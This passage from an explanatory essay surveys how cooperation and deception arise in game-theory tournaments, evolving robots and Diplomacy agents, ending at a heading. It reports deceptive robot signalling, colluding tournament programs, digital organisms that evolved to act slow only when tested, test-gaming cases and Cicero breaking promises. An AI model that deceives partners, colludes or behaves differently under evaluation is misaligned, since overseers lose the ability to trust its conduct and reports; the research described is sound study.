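In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1987), Axelrod replaced the human programmers with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm is a form of the selection over generations described earlier, and the offspring of two high scorers combine parts of both. Each strategy was a table that listed a move for every possible history of the last three rounds. A round has four possible outcomes, so three rounds have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories. Six more entries stood in for the missing history at the start of a game. Each of the 70 entries could be either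 cooperate or defect, which gives about 10²¹ possible strategies, far too many to test one by one.

Axelrod started each run with 20 random strategies and scored them against eight programs chosen to represent the second tournament. After 50 generations, most runs had produced strategies that behaved much like tit-for-tat. But in 11 of the 40 runs, the evolved strategies did substantially better than tit-for-tat. They defected on the first move, and sometimes on the second, and used the partner's response to tell whether they could exploit it. If they could not, they switched to cooperating.

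These strategies broke the rule against defecting first, and this worked because the eight opponents never changed. Axelrod also ran a version in which the evolving strategies played one another. Defection spread at first because random strategies do not punish it, but then strategies that returned cooperation for cooperation took over. Anyone who trains agents in a simulated society also has to choose between fixed and evolving partners. Agents trained against fixed partners can learn exactly which of them are safe to cheat.

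### One mistaken move

All these programs carried out their moves perfectly. Critics soon asked what would happen with noise, a small chance that a player's move comes out as the opposite of what it intended. Suppose player A means to cooperate in round 3 but defects by mistake:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat, player A** | C | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C | D |
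| **Tit-for-tat, player B** | C | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| **Win-stay lose-shift, player A** | C | C | D (mistake) | D | C | C | C |
| **Win-stay lose-shift, player B** | C | C | C | D | C | C | C |

With tit-for-tat, B copies A's defection in round 4 while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They swap roles every round after that until another mistake occurs. Each now averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3. The next mistake is equally likely to restore cooperation or to start mutual defection, which lasts until another mistake.

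If mistakes are rare, two tit-for-tat players will spend a quarter of their time in mutual cooperation, half taking turns defecting against each other, and a quarter in mutual defection in the long run. Each then averages 0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25 points per round, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins. Making mistakes rarer delays the first breakdown but doesn't raise this average.

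In the actual tournament, Knight and colleagues found that flipping 1% of moves reduced average cooperation from 75% to 65%. Borufsen's program came tenth, still ahead of tit-for-tat. The researchers point out that the comparison is a little unfair to the original entrants, because many would have written more forgiving programs if the rules had mentioned noise.

### Generosity and win-stay lose-shift

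The simplest repair is to let some defections go unpunished. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability g after its partner defects. When g is 1/3, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average before one player forgives and cooperation resumes.

If g is too high, partners will take advantage. Defecting once and then making amends gains 2 points, but the 3-point loss from retaliation comes only with probability 1 − g. If later rounds count about as much as the present one, defecting brings no net gain as long as 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so g can be at most 1/3. The mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in 1992 that in noisy evolving populations, tit-for-tat helps drive out defectors, but generous tit-for-tat then replaces it.

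A year later they proposed a different fix, win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov. It repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3, and switches if it earned 1 or 0. In the table, A's mistaken defection earns 5, so A defects again, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation two rounds after the mistake.

The mistake and this recovery lose the two players 5 points between them, compared with an average of 3 under generous tit-for-tat. Nowak and Sigmund base their case for win-stay lose-shift on what happens in an evolving population. Among generous players, agents that always cooperate do as well as everyone else and can become common by chance, after which defectors can invade and exploit them. Win-stay lose-shift keeps unconditional cooperators from spreading, because a player using it who defects by mistake against one of them earns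 5 points and keeps defecting.

So this strategy helps keep a population cooperative partly by exploiting its most trusting members, which makes it untrustworthy by the definition used here. It also does badly against a partner that always defects, because it switches back to cooperation every second round. That partner averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3 points, as much as an honest partner would.

### Sixty programs and a secret handshake

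In 2004 the computer scientist Graham Kendall organised a competition to mark the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book. Entrants could submit more than one program, and a team from the University of Southampton submitted 60 of the 223. Each Southampton program opened with a fixed sequence of five to ten moves that the others could recognise. When two of them identified each other, one cooperated for the rest of the game while the other defected, so the defector earned 5 points per round and the cooperator earned none. If a program did not recognise its opponent, it defected to hold down the opponent's score.

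Southampton programs took the first three places. Many of their teammates finished near the bottom.

These programs coordinated very well, which people might casually call cooperation, but a pair that plays this way earns 5 points per round in total, whereas two players that both cooperate earn 6. The team as a whole scored lower than it could have, and it also lowered the scores of the outsiders it played. It won because the competition ranked individual programs, so the team needed only a few near the top.

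A designer who judges a simulated society by how well its groups perform could make the same mistake. A group may succeed by sacrificing some of its members or by harming everyone outside it. It would be better to measure the total that all agents earn, including outsiders, and how the worst-off fare. The Southampton team's entry also resembled the swarm of puppets that worried one of ozb's critics, since dozens of its programs existed only to raise the scores of a few others. The scoring didn't penalize this, so an evolutionary process could discover it as readily as a team of programmers, as long as a program's helpers survived along with it.

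### Extortion by arithmetic

For decades, most people who studied the game assumed that neither player could control how the gains were divided. In 2012 William Press, a computational scientist, and the physicist Freeman Dyson showed that one player can. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* summarises their proof: a player that looks only at the previous round can force a linear relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the opponent does. Press and Dyson called such strategies zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* writes the relation as:

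opponent's score = l + s × (own score − l)

Here l is a baseline payoff and s is the slope, both of which the player chooses within limits. An extortionate strategy sets l to 1, the payoff for mutual defection. With s at 0.5, whatever the extortioner earns above 1 is twice what its opponent earns above 1. This strategy, Extort-2, chooses its next move with these probabilities:

| Last round (extortioner, opponent) | Payoffs | Chance that the extortioner now cooperates | Change from last round |
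|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 8/9 | −1/9 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0, 5 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 5, 0 | 1/3 | +1/3 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column explains why the opponent cannot escape. It compares the chance of cooperating now with what the extortioner did last time, which counts as 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot go on rising or falling for ever. The probabilities are chosen so that in each row the change equals one ninth of:

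(extortioner's payoff − 1)/2 − (opponent's payoff − 1)

In the first row, for instance, the expression is 1 − 2 = −1, and one ninth of it is −1/9. If the changes average zero, the expression does too, so the extortioner's average surplus over 1 must be twice the opponent's.

If the opponent always cooperates, Extort-2 cooperates in three rounds out of four and defects in the other. Extort-2 averages 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.5 points per round, and its opponent averages 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. If the opponent always defects, both earn 1. Full cooperation is therefore the opponent's best reply, even though Extort-2 gets most of the benefit. An opponent that adjusts its play to raise its own score, as a learning agent does, will tend to move towards full cooperation.

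Tit-for-tat is one of the opponents that do not give in to Extort-2. It keeps the two players' scores equal in the long run, and Extort-2 allows equal scores only when both are 1. Their games end in mutual defection, much as the game against JOSS did.

### Why generosity spreads further

An extortioner does well in a single game but has more trouble in an evolving population. When two Extort-2 players meet, each tries to take twice the other's surplus. This is possible only if neither has any surplus, so both get a payoff of 1.

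The biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin examined generous zero-determinant strategies, which set the baseline l at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. With s again at 0.5, whenever the scores fall short of 3, the generous player bears twice as much of the shortfall as its opponent. Its opponent can reach 3 only by cooperating. Combining the two linear relations gives the long-run averages:

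| | Against Extort-2 | Against the generous strategy |
|---|---|---|
| **Extort-2 earns** | 1 | 2.33 |
| **The generous strategy earns** | 1.67 | 3 |

The generous player loses to the extortioner, 1.67 to 2.33. But against either kind of partner, it earns more than an extortioner would, so in a large population it spreads whatever the starting mix. A lone extortioner is ahead in a population of two, level with the others in a population of three, and behind in any larger one.

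Extortioners can invade a population that never retaliates. The first extortioner among unconditional cooperators earns 3.5, while the cooperators earn about 3. But as extortioners multiply, they meet one another more often and earn only 1 when they do. An unconditional cooperator in a population made up almost entirely of extortioners earns 2.25, more than the extortioners around it. Extortion therefore does worse as it spreads, as HARRINGTON did.

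Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament with the programs from Stewart and Plotkin's tournament added. The generous zero-determinant strategy came first, with 2.834 points per round. Generous tit-for-tat came third and ordinary tit-for-tat fourth. The other zero-determinant strategies were scattered across the ranking.

People sometimes give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes experiments in which people played against computer programs. When the games were long enough and the players knew they faced a computer, the extortionate programs scored higher than the generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. This is compatible with the results from evolving populations, because the programs never met other extortioners and their opponents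 gained nothing by resisting a machine that would not change its behaviour.

Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, used a supercomputer to search through strategies that remember the last three rounds. A tiny fraction were "friendly rivals", which cooperate with copies of themselves and do not let any opponent come out ahead in the long run. One of them, CAPRI, dominated the other strategies in evolutionary simulations under various conditions.

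### What wins across thousands of tournaments

Researchers had often announced a new best strategy after testing it against a handful of opponents. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, tested 195 strategies in 45,600 tournaments. They drew fields of 3 to 195 players at random and had each field play four kinds of tournament: standard, with noise, with an uncertain ending, and with both. Their main results for the noisy and uncertain tournaments include only those in which the chance of a flipped move, or of the game ending after a given round, was at most 10%.

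No strategy did well in all four kinds of tournament, and tit-for-tat was not in the top fifteen in any of them. In standard tournaments, ten of the top fifteen were strategies that Harper, Knight and colleagues had trained for *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2017). They used evolutionary and similar algorithms to tune lookup tables like Axelrod's, small neural networks and other kinds of program. These strategies had an advantage because their training opponents came from the same library as the tournament entrants, but they still did well against randomly chosen sets of opponents. In noisy tournaments, DBS, a program designed to tell accidental defections from deliberate ones, typically came first.

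Glynatsi and colleagues compared the traits of the winners with Axelrod's advice:

| Axelrod's advice | What the 2024 analysis found |
|---|---|
| Do not be the first to defect | Sound if there is no noise or games are long |
| Return both cooperation and defection | Sound, but retaliate readily in short games and be more generous when there is noise |
| Do not try to outscore your partner | Winners were a little envious |
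| Do not be too clever | Complicated strategies often won |
| (no equivalent) | Cooperate about as often as the average player in the field |

Axelrod's advice to be nice holds up best in conditions like those of his own tournaments. In standard tournaments, strategies that cooperated more often tended to rank higher. In noisy tournaments they tended to rank lower, and this reversal was strong when the ending was also uncertain. The case for generosity is also less simple than the table suggests. Across the whole field, strategies that cooperated more readily after a partner defected tended to rank lower in all four kinds of tournament. But the winners of noisy tournaments forgave a good part of the time, so some forgiveness helped strategies that were strong in other ways.

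The last row may explain tit-for-tat's early success. A player that copies its partners' moves cooperates about as often as they do, whichever strategies it faces.

Two of the high-ranking programs, BackStabber and DoubleCrosser, were plainly untrustworthy. They had access to the number of rounds in a game and defected in the last two. Both made the top fifteen in standard tournaments and the top five in noisy ones. Neither was among the leaders when the number of rounds was uncertain.

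The trained strategies that won were selectively envious, cooperating with strong opponents and taking advantage of weak ones. Pure extortioners rarely ranked high because they tried to exploit every opponent and could not return to cooperation with the strong ones. Knight and colleagues saw the same pattern in their largest tournament, which had 272 programs. The leaders cooperated closely with one another and much less with programs near the bottom.

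That is the behaviour ozb's society would have to prevent, and the tournaments gave programs no reason to avoid it. A program could respond to earlier moves in its current game, but it had no information about how its opponent had treated other programs. A program could therefore cheat a weak opponent in one game and still have a clean record when it played a strong one in the next.

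## Robots and digital organisms that evolved to conceal and feign

The programs in Axelrod's tournaments could communicate only through their moves. In the 2000s, researchers in Lausanne, Switzerland, bred small robots that could also switch on a blue light for other robots to see. The researchers didn't program the robots to use the light honestly or dishonestly. How the robots came to use it depended on which robots they lived with and how the researchers chose the parents of each generation.

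### Food, poison and a blue light

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, placed groups of ten robots in an arena three metres square, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off the same red light, which a robot could see from anywhere. To tell them apart, it had to drive onto the disc of paper under one of them. A robot gained a point for every twentieth of a second it spent at the food and lost a point for every twentieth at the poison. Each robot could also emit blue light. Doing so did not lower its score directly, but a robot that lit up at the food could attract rivals. Only eight robots fitted around the food, and they sometimes pushed each other away from it.

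A simple neural network with thirty connections linked each robot's sensors to its two tracks and its light. A 240-bit genome set the strength of these connections. The first genomes were random, so the first robots could not steer towards food. To make each generation, the researchers copied the genomes of successful robots, occasionally recombined two of them, and flipped each bit with a probability of 1%. They did this for 500 generations in a physics simulator, with 1,000 robots in 100 colonies. Real robots loaded with the resulting genomes behaved as the simulated ones had.

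The researchers varied two conditions. Each colony consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. The parents of the next generation were either the 200 robots with the best individual scores or all the robots in the 20 best colonies. Choosing whole colonies, a form of group selection, removes the reward for competing with companions, because a robot that takes another's place at the food leaves the colony's average score unchanged.

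The researchers ran each of the four combinations 20 times and compared the results with colonies whose blue lights they had disabled:

| | Best individuals become parents | Best colonies become parents |
|---|---|---|
| **Clones** | Honest signals; colonies did better than without lights | Honest signals; colonies did better than without lights |
| **Unrelated robots** | Misleading signals; colonies did worse than without lights | Honest signals; colonies did better than without lights |

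When colonies were made up of clones and competed with one another as groups, two kinds of honest signal evolved. In 12 runs, robots lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those eight they avoided blue light. Signalling at the food worked better, with an average score of 260 against 197, probably because a robot can keep its light on the whole time it feeds. Yet no run switched from one system to the other in the last 200 generations. Changing either the signal or the response would have created a mismatch between them, so the colony's score would have fallen before it could improve.

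Unrelated robots selected as individuals, by contrast, tended to light up far from the food in all 20 runs. In 17 of those runs, other robots still approached the light. Floreano and colleagues tested this by placing robots half a metre from a stationary robot with its light on and checking whether they moved closer. Although a robot with thirty connections has beliefs only in the loosest sense, its light fits the functional definition of deception because other robots reacted as if the light marked food, and the sender had less competition if they went to the wrong place.

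Robots kept approaching blue light even when it was misleading, probably because, according to Floreano and colleagues, it had been informative in the early generations. At that stage, robots switched their lights on at random, but they gathered at the food, so the area around it was the brightest. Approaching blue light was therefore a good way to find food, and once most robots did so, a robot could gain by shining its light away from the food. The attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations, as this account would predict.

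### Why the signal faded but did not disappear

In a follow-up, *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) examined this process in the condition that had produced misleading signals. They again used groups of ten unrelated robots and selected the best individuals.

They measured how much the blue light revealed about where the food was, on a scale from 0 to 1. They divided a robot's view into four quarters, ranked them by brightness and recorded how often the food lay in each. The score is 0 if the food lies in each quarter equally often and 1 if it always lies in the brightest. If the food lay in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time, the score would be 0.12.

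For comparison, the researchers first ran an experiment in which the robots had to flash at random. As the robots became better at gathering at the food, the light revealed more about where the food was, and the robots' attraction to the light kept growing. When the researchers let the use of the light evolve, the score rose to 0.12 by generation 16 and then fell. By generation 52, robots were less likely to light up at the food than at the poison. This is concealment more than lying, since a robot that stays dark does not direct others to the wrong place.

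The robots never went completely dark, however. The amount of information levelled off after 50 to 100 generations, and robots remained slightly attracted to blue light until the end. This happened because the number of points a robot lost by lighting up at the food depended on how many rivals responded. While robots were strongly attracted to blue light, any robot that lit up at the food soon attracted rivals and lost points, so selection favoured darker robots. But as lights at the food became rarer, blue light became a less reliable sign of food, and robots gained less by approaching it. Their attraction weakened from about generation 36. A robot that still lit up at the food then drew fewer rivals, so it lost few points and left almost as many offspring as a dark one.

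Mutation keeps some robots lit even though selection favors dark ones. Suppose that one newborn robot in a hundred mutates from dark to lit, and that lit robots have half as many offspring as dark ones. Lit robots will then settle at about 2% of the population, where mutation adds them as fast as selection removes them. If they instead have 10% fewer offspring than dark robots, they will settle at about 10% of the population.

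Mitri and colleagues tested the role of mutation by cutting the rates of mutation and recombination to a hundredth of their earlier values from generation 250 onwards. The robots then lit up for 8% of their time at the food instead of 12%. But with fewer harmful mutations, they also foraged better and spent more time there, so their lights revealed as much about the food as before.

The averages don't show how much the robots differed. In the last ten generations, 61.5% never lit up at the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. Someone who tested three robots at random would have had nearly a one-in-four chance of picking three that never lit up at the food, and might have concluded that none of the population did.

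Robots can also conceal food without dimming their lights. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories of unexpected results from people who work with simulated evolution. In one, robots in these experiments still lit up after finding food but drove behind it, where the others could not see them.

### More relatives, more reliable signals

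The 2007 study compared only clones with unrelated robots. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, tested five levels of relatedness, from 0 to 1, in groups of eight robots, and always selected the best individuals. The more closely related the robots were, the more reliably their lights indicated the food and the better they foraged. Unrelated robots did worse than robots that could not see blue light.

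How often the robots flashed was a poor guide to their honesty. Closely related robots did not flash more than unrelated ones overall, but they flashed more at the food. Across runs, more flashing went with higher scores among clones (a correlation of 0.88) but tended to go with lower scores among unrelated robots (−0.49). The researchers could see the difference because they measured what reached the receivers' cameras. Counting the messages that agents send in a simulated society would be just as poor a guide to their honesty.

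### Hamilton's rule

Biologists explain the effect of relatedness by kin selection. A gene that makes an animal help others at its own expense can still spread if those others tend to carry the same gene. William Hamilton expressed this in 1964 as a condition for helpful behaviour to become more common:

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, b is the number gained by those it helps, and r is the relatedness between the helper and those it helps, which is 1 for clones and 0 for individuals no more alike than random members of the population.

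Biologists can rarely measure b and c in animals, but the designer of a simulation can set them. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) describes simulated groups of eight tiny robots that pushed food items to a white wall. For each item, one output of the robot's neural network determined whether it kept c points for itself or earned nothing and gave the other seven b points in total.

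In a group with three clones of one genome, three of another and two of a third, a quarter of a robot's companions share its genome on average, so r is 0.25. If c is 1 and b is 8, rb is 0.25 × 8 = 2, which is more than c, so sharing should spread. Of the 8 points gained, an average of 2 go to copies of the sharer's own genome. The other 6 go to genomes no more inclined to share than the population average, so they don't affect whether sharing spreads. If b were 3, rb would be 0.75, and the robots should evolve to keep their food.

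Waibel and colleagues tried 25 combinations of relatedness and the ratio of c to b, and ran 20 separate populations of each for 500 generations. Sharing became common whenever rb was greater than c and rare whenever it was smaller. When the two were equal, average sharing stayed near its starting level of one half, though it drifted up in some populations and down in others.

Unrelated robots almost stopped sharing even when b was 100 times c, meaning that each shared item would have given the group 100 times as many points as a kept one. This was an extreme social dilemma. The results were similar for pairs of robots in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, where clones came to help each other often and unrelated robots helped less than they would have by chance.

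The food-sharing test made it easier for the rule to hold in one respect, because the values of b and c did not depend on how many other robots shared. Waibel and colleagues point out that in nature they often do. But the rule held even though single mutations often had large effects on behaviour, which the original theory did not allow for.

None of these robots could recognise a companion or remember its past behaviour, so they could not play anything like tit-for-tat. Honesty could therefore evolve only through kinship or group selection. Floreano and colleagues describe a pattern in which elaborate communication occurs among kin. They call humans a notable exception and suggest reciprocity and reputation as possible reasons.

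A designer could reproduce either condition in a simulated society by filling it with copies of one agent or by rewarding whole groups. Whether anything like kinship could hold between AI systems and people is a separate question. Rewarding groups can lower performance, though. Among colonies with disabled lights, unrelated robots selected by colony foraged worst, probably because the researchers copied every robot in a winning colony, including the bad foragers. Robots from different colonies never met, so the experiments don't show how robots that were honest with their own colony would have treated outsiders.

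### Cooperation that was hard to lose

Cooperation can outlast the conditions that favoured it. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment with Aevol, a program that simulates evolving genomes. Its digital organisms could secrete a molecule that helped all their neighbours but reduced their own fitness. The researchers kept this penalty low until secretion had evolved, and then raised it. Most populations soon lost the genes for secretion. A few kept them, and did so again when the researchers repeated the high-penalty stage many times from the same starting population.

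In the populations that kept cooperating, the secretion genes often overlapped on the genome with genes essential for metabolism. A mutation that stopped secretion was likely to damage metabolism too, so most organisms that stopped cooperating failed, despite being freed from the burden of secretion. This result is more hopeful than those from the robots for anyone who wants agents to keep cooperating when it no longer benefits them. But the overlap arose by chance, and only in some populations.

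### Playing dead in the test

The robots misled or hid from one another. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, contributed to the collection a case in which digital organisms got past his own test.

The organisms were short computer programs that copied themselves. Those that performed certain tasks ran faster and so replicated faster. Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to isolate their resistance to harmful mutations by preventing them from evolving to replicate faster. After every mutation, his system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent.

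Replication rates stayed flat at first and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. The organisms had evolved not to replicate when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the normal environment.

He changed the test so that its inputs varied at random, as they did in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of seeming slow when tested. The system tested only new mutants, so exact copies of an organism that passed were not tested.

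The organisms had no aim or plan and didn't need to know that there was a test. Selection over generations produced the behaviour that fooled Ofria. Suppose that among 1,000 mutants that replicate faster, 999 are fast everywhere and one happens to stall when it receives the inputs used in the test. The system deletes the 999 and keeps the one, which then outbreeds its slower neighbours. After many rounds of this, the organisms look as if someone had designed them to evade the test. By Shkolnikov's standard, misleading Ofria was part of the cause of the behaviour, since organisms that failed to do so left no descendants.

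Ngo worried that agents might be clever enough to work out that they should feign obedience. Ofria's organisms show that feigning can also arise without any reasoning, if a test eliminates agents based only on how they appear. Cannell's scheme could produce feigning in the same way.

In other cases in the collection, programs also passed a test without having the ability it was supposed to measure. In one, simulated agents had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best ones ignored the objects almost entirely. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so an agent could score perfectly by eating every second item. Randomising the order solved the problem. In another case, a program that evolved to repair faulty software had to fix a sorting routine. It made the routine return an empty list, which the tests did not count as out of order.

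These stories can't show how often such things happen. Lehman and colleagues picked them from 90 submissions because they were surprising, and Ofria's is a brief recollection without data. Lehman and colleagues think the most common source of surprise in digital evolution is probably a gap between what researchers mean to select and what they actually select. They advise researchers to look for loopholes as an adversary would, and to watch what the evolved agents do instead of relying on their scores.

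Ofria eventually solved his problem by abandoning the separate test. He tracked how fast organisms replicated in the normal environment and deleted any that outpaced their ancestors. This worked because he could measure the replication rate, which he wanted to control, wherever replication occurred. Trustworthiness would be much harder to measure this way because it includes what an agent does when nobody would notice.

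## Diplomacy: agents that make and break agreements

The robots in Lausanne could mislead one another but could not make promises. Agents that play the board game Diplomacy make promises every turn, and researchers can compare each promise with what the agent does next.

In Diplomacy, seven players control the powers of Europe on the eve of the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 of them wins outright. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then all reveal the orders for their armies and fleets at once. Every unit is equally strong, so a player rarely gets far alone. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) gives an example in which a red army in Burgundy and a blue army in Gascony both try to enter Paris, and neither succeeds. If another red army in Picardy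 supports the first one, the first one enters. Support can also come from another player's army, and much of the negotiation is about getting it, but the rules don't enforce promises.

Promises are harder to keep in Diplomacy than in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where two players can cooperate indefinitely and both do well. Only one player can win a game of Diplomacy outright, so allies gain at other players' expense and eventually become obstacles to each other.

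### How two agents reach a deal

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) started with agents that played without communicating. The agents had learned first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. Each used one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate every player's chance of winning from a given position. The researchers stopped training these networks and added procedures for negotiating contracts, which restrict what two agents may do on the next turn.

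They tried two protocols. In the first, Mutual Proposal, the only contract is peace. Neither side may move into a province the other occupies, take one of its supply centres, or help anyone else do so. The contract takes effect if both agents propose it. To decide whether to propose peace, an agent simulates the next turn many times with the contract and many times without it, then compares its average chance of winning in the two cases.

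In the second protocol, Propose-Choose, a contract specifies the exact orders for every unit on both sides. Each agent can offer one contract to each other agent. It then picks a single contract from those it has offered or received, and two agents have a deal only if both pick the same one. An agent that asks for too much is likely to lose its partner to a rival with a better offer.

The agents look for balanced deals using the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory. They score a contract by estimating how much it would raise each side's chance of winning, compared with having no deal, and multiplying the two gains. Suppose one agent has a 20% chance of winning without a deal and the other has 10%. A contract that raises these to 26% and 11% scores 6 × 1 = 6. One that raises them to 23% and 13% scores 3 × 3 = 9, so the agents prefer it, even though the first contract has the larger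 total gain. They can't examine every contract, because a turn has at least 10²¹ combinations of legal moves, so they sample promising ones. They also consider the deals each side could make with someone else.

Kramár and colleagues first tested Baseline Negotiators, agents that always kept their contracts. These agents won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not communicate under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. The advantage grew as more of the seven players could negotiate.

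### What betrayal earned, and two ways to answer it

The researchers then introduced agents that could break their contracts, and others that responded when someone did:

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Simple Deviator | Agrees to contracts, then moves as if it had agreed to nothing |
| Conditional Deviator | Assumes its partner will keep the contract, and breaks it whenever that looks even slightly better |
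| Binary Negotiator | Keeps its contracts, but stops dealing with any agent that breaks one with it |
| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps its contracts, but tries to reduce the winning chances of any agent that breaks one with it |
| Learned Deviator | Keeps its contracts until breaking one looks both profitable and safe |

Both the Simple and the Conditional Deviators beat the Baseline Negotiators. The Simple Deviator doesn't plan around its partner's promise, but it still benefits because the contract restricts only the partner. The Conditional Deviator, which plans around that promise, won two to three times as often as the agents that kept their word.

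Binary Negotiators greatly reduced this advantage and sometimes reversed it, but Conditional Deviators could still win more often when there were only a few Binary Negotiators. Refusing to deal with a cheat deprives it of future contracts but doesn't otherwise restrict how it plays.

After a breach, Sanctioning Agents go further and choose the moves that maximize their own chance of winning minus the deviator's. Suppose one move gives a Sanctioning Agent a 20% chance and the deviator 30%, while another gives them 17% and 22%. The first move scores −10 and the second −5, so the agent picks the second, giving up 3 percentage points of its own chance to lower the deviator's by 8. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, they won much more often than the deviators did. Only the cheated agent retaliates, but that was enough because Conditional Deviators break contracts so readily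 that they provoke retaliation early in the game.

### The agent that waited

A more patient betrayer might still do well, so Kramár and colleagues tuned the Learned Deviator to play against six Sanctioning Agents. It breaks an agreement only when doing so would immediately improve its position by more than one threshold and its partners' ability to retaliate is below another. The researchers tested many pairs of thresholds, each over more than 40,000 games, and chose the pair that won most often.

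Under Mutual Proposal, the best version kept 99.8% of its contracts and won only 1.7% more often than a Sanctioning Agent. Under Propose-Choose, it kept 99.7% and won only 1.0% more often. The sanctions had therefore removed nearly all the gain from betrayal. If every game has one winner, a 1.7% advantage means winning about 14.5% of games, compared with 14.25% for each of the other players.

The remaining breaches came late. Under Mutual Proposal, the Learned Deviator first broke a contract on turn 82 on average, in games that averaged 101 turns. It won 53% of those games, probably in part because it broke contracts when its rivals were weak. So late in a game, it had little future benefit left to lose, and the condition that makes honesty the better strategy no longer held. Its record of keeping 99.8% of its contracts is therefore weak evidence of trustworthiness. BackStabber used a similar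 strategy in the prisoner's dilemma, defecting in the last two rounds.

Whether punishment was worthwhile depended on how often the agents had to use it. When nobody broke a contract, Sanctioning Agents played exactly like Baseline Negotiators, so the threat of punishment did not affect their chance of winning. Carrying out the threat lowered that chance, and lowered it further when there were more deviators. Kramár and colleagues also examined what might happen if Sanctioning Agents could change their behaviour. They found that the population was close to stable but not fully so, because agents had some incentive to stop punishing or to start breaking contracts themselves.

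The researchers suggest that having the same players meet over many games could help, as could a system for tracking reputations. In their experiments, agents didn't carry grudges from one game to the next. The designers also built in the readiness to punish, so the study doesn't show that agents would learn it on their own.

### Cicero

DeepMind's agents negotiated in a formal code. Cicero, which Meta announced in November 2022, negotiated with people in ordinary English. Meta (2022) called it the first AI to reach human-level performance in Diplomacy. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown et al., 2022) describes how it worked.

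Cicero combined a planning program with a language model that was small by later standards. The planner predicted what each player would do and chose Cicero's moves. The language model had learned from nearly 13 million messages in about 40,000 human games, and it turned the planner's choices into messages. Meta made these messages more honest in several ways:

- To teach the model how messages relate to plans, the researchers labelled each message in the human games with the moves it seemed to imply. The program that produced these labels had learned only from cases in which an automatic lie detector judged that the player was telling the truth.
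- During play, Cicero wrote its messages on the basis of the moves it actually intended to make that turn.
- A filter looked for messages that contradicted this plan. In a test on about 1,000 messages, it caught 65% of those it should have.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. It scored 25.8% on average, more than double its opponents' 12.4%, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. It came second among the 19 who played at least five. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that Cicero reached this level while they controlled its dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Meta also promoted honesty as one of Cicero's strengths.

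### The dispute over its honesty

*AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* (Park et al., 2023) began as a critique of Meta's claim that Cicero was honest. In one of its examples, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. (The 2025 work that also has *AI Deception* in its title is separate.)

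Cicero's design allowed betrayal. It revised its plan every time it sent or received a message, and it carried out the latest version at the end of the turn. A message could therefore be true when Cicero sent it and false before the turn ended, and Cicero did not have to tell the other player. The planner chose moves only for the current turn. Cicero's messages about later turns relied on a prediction of what a human would do, so a promise about next year did not have to match anything Cicero planned. Another filter removed messages that would hurt Cicero's prospects, such as one that revealed an attack to its target, which could give the target a false sense of safety without Cicero telling a lie.

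Meta's claim about Cicero's honesty is strongest if honesty means that a message matches the sender's plan at the time. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that some messages didn't meet even this standard. Trustworthiness requires more, because a broken promise does the same harm to a partner who relied on it whether or not Cicero meant it at the time. Cicero made a new plan each turn and didn't account for how its messages would affect its relationships over the rest of the game.

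Meta also did not tell the opponents that they were playing against an AI in those particular games. It expected people to treat a known bot differently, and in earlier experiments some players had tried to identify the bot so that they could attack it. The researchers told everyone afterwards. Cicero still benefited from its opponents' false belief during the games, although Meta, not Cicero, had decided not to tell them.

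### Did people lie more than Cicero?

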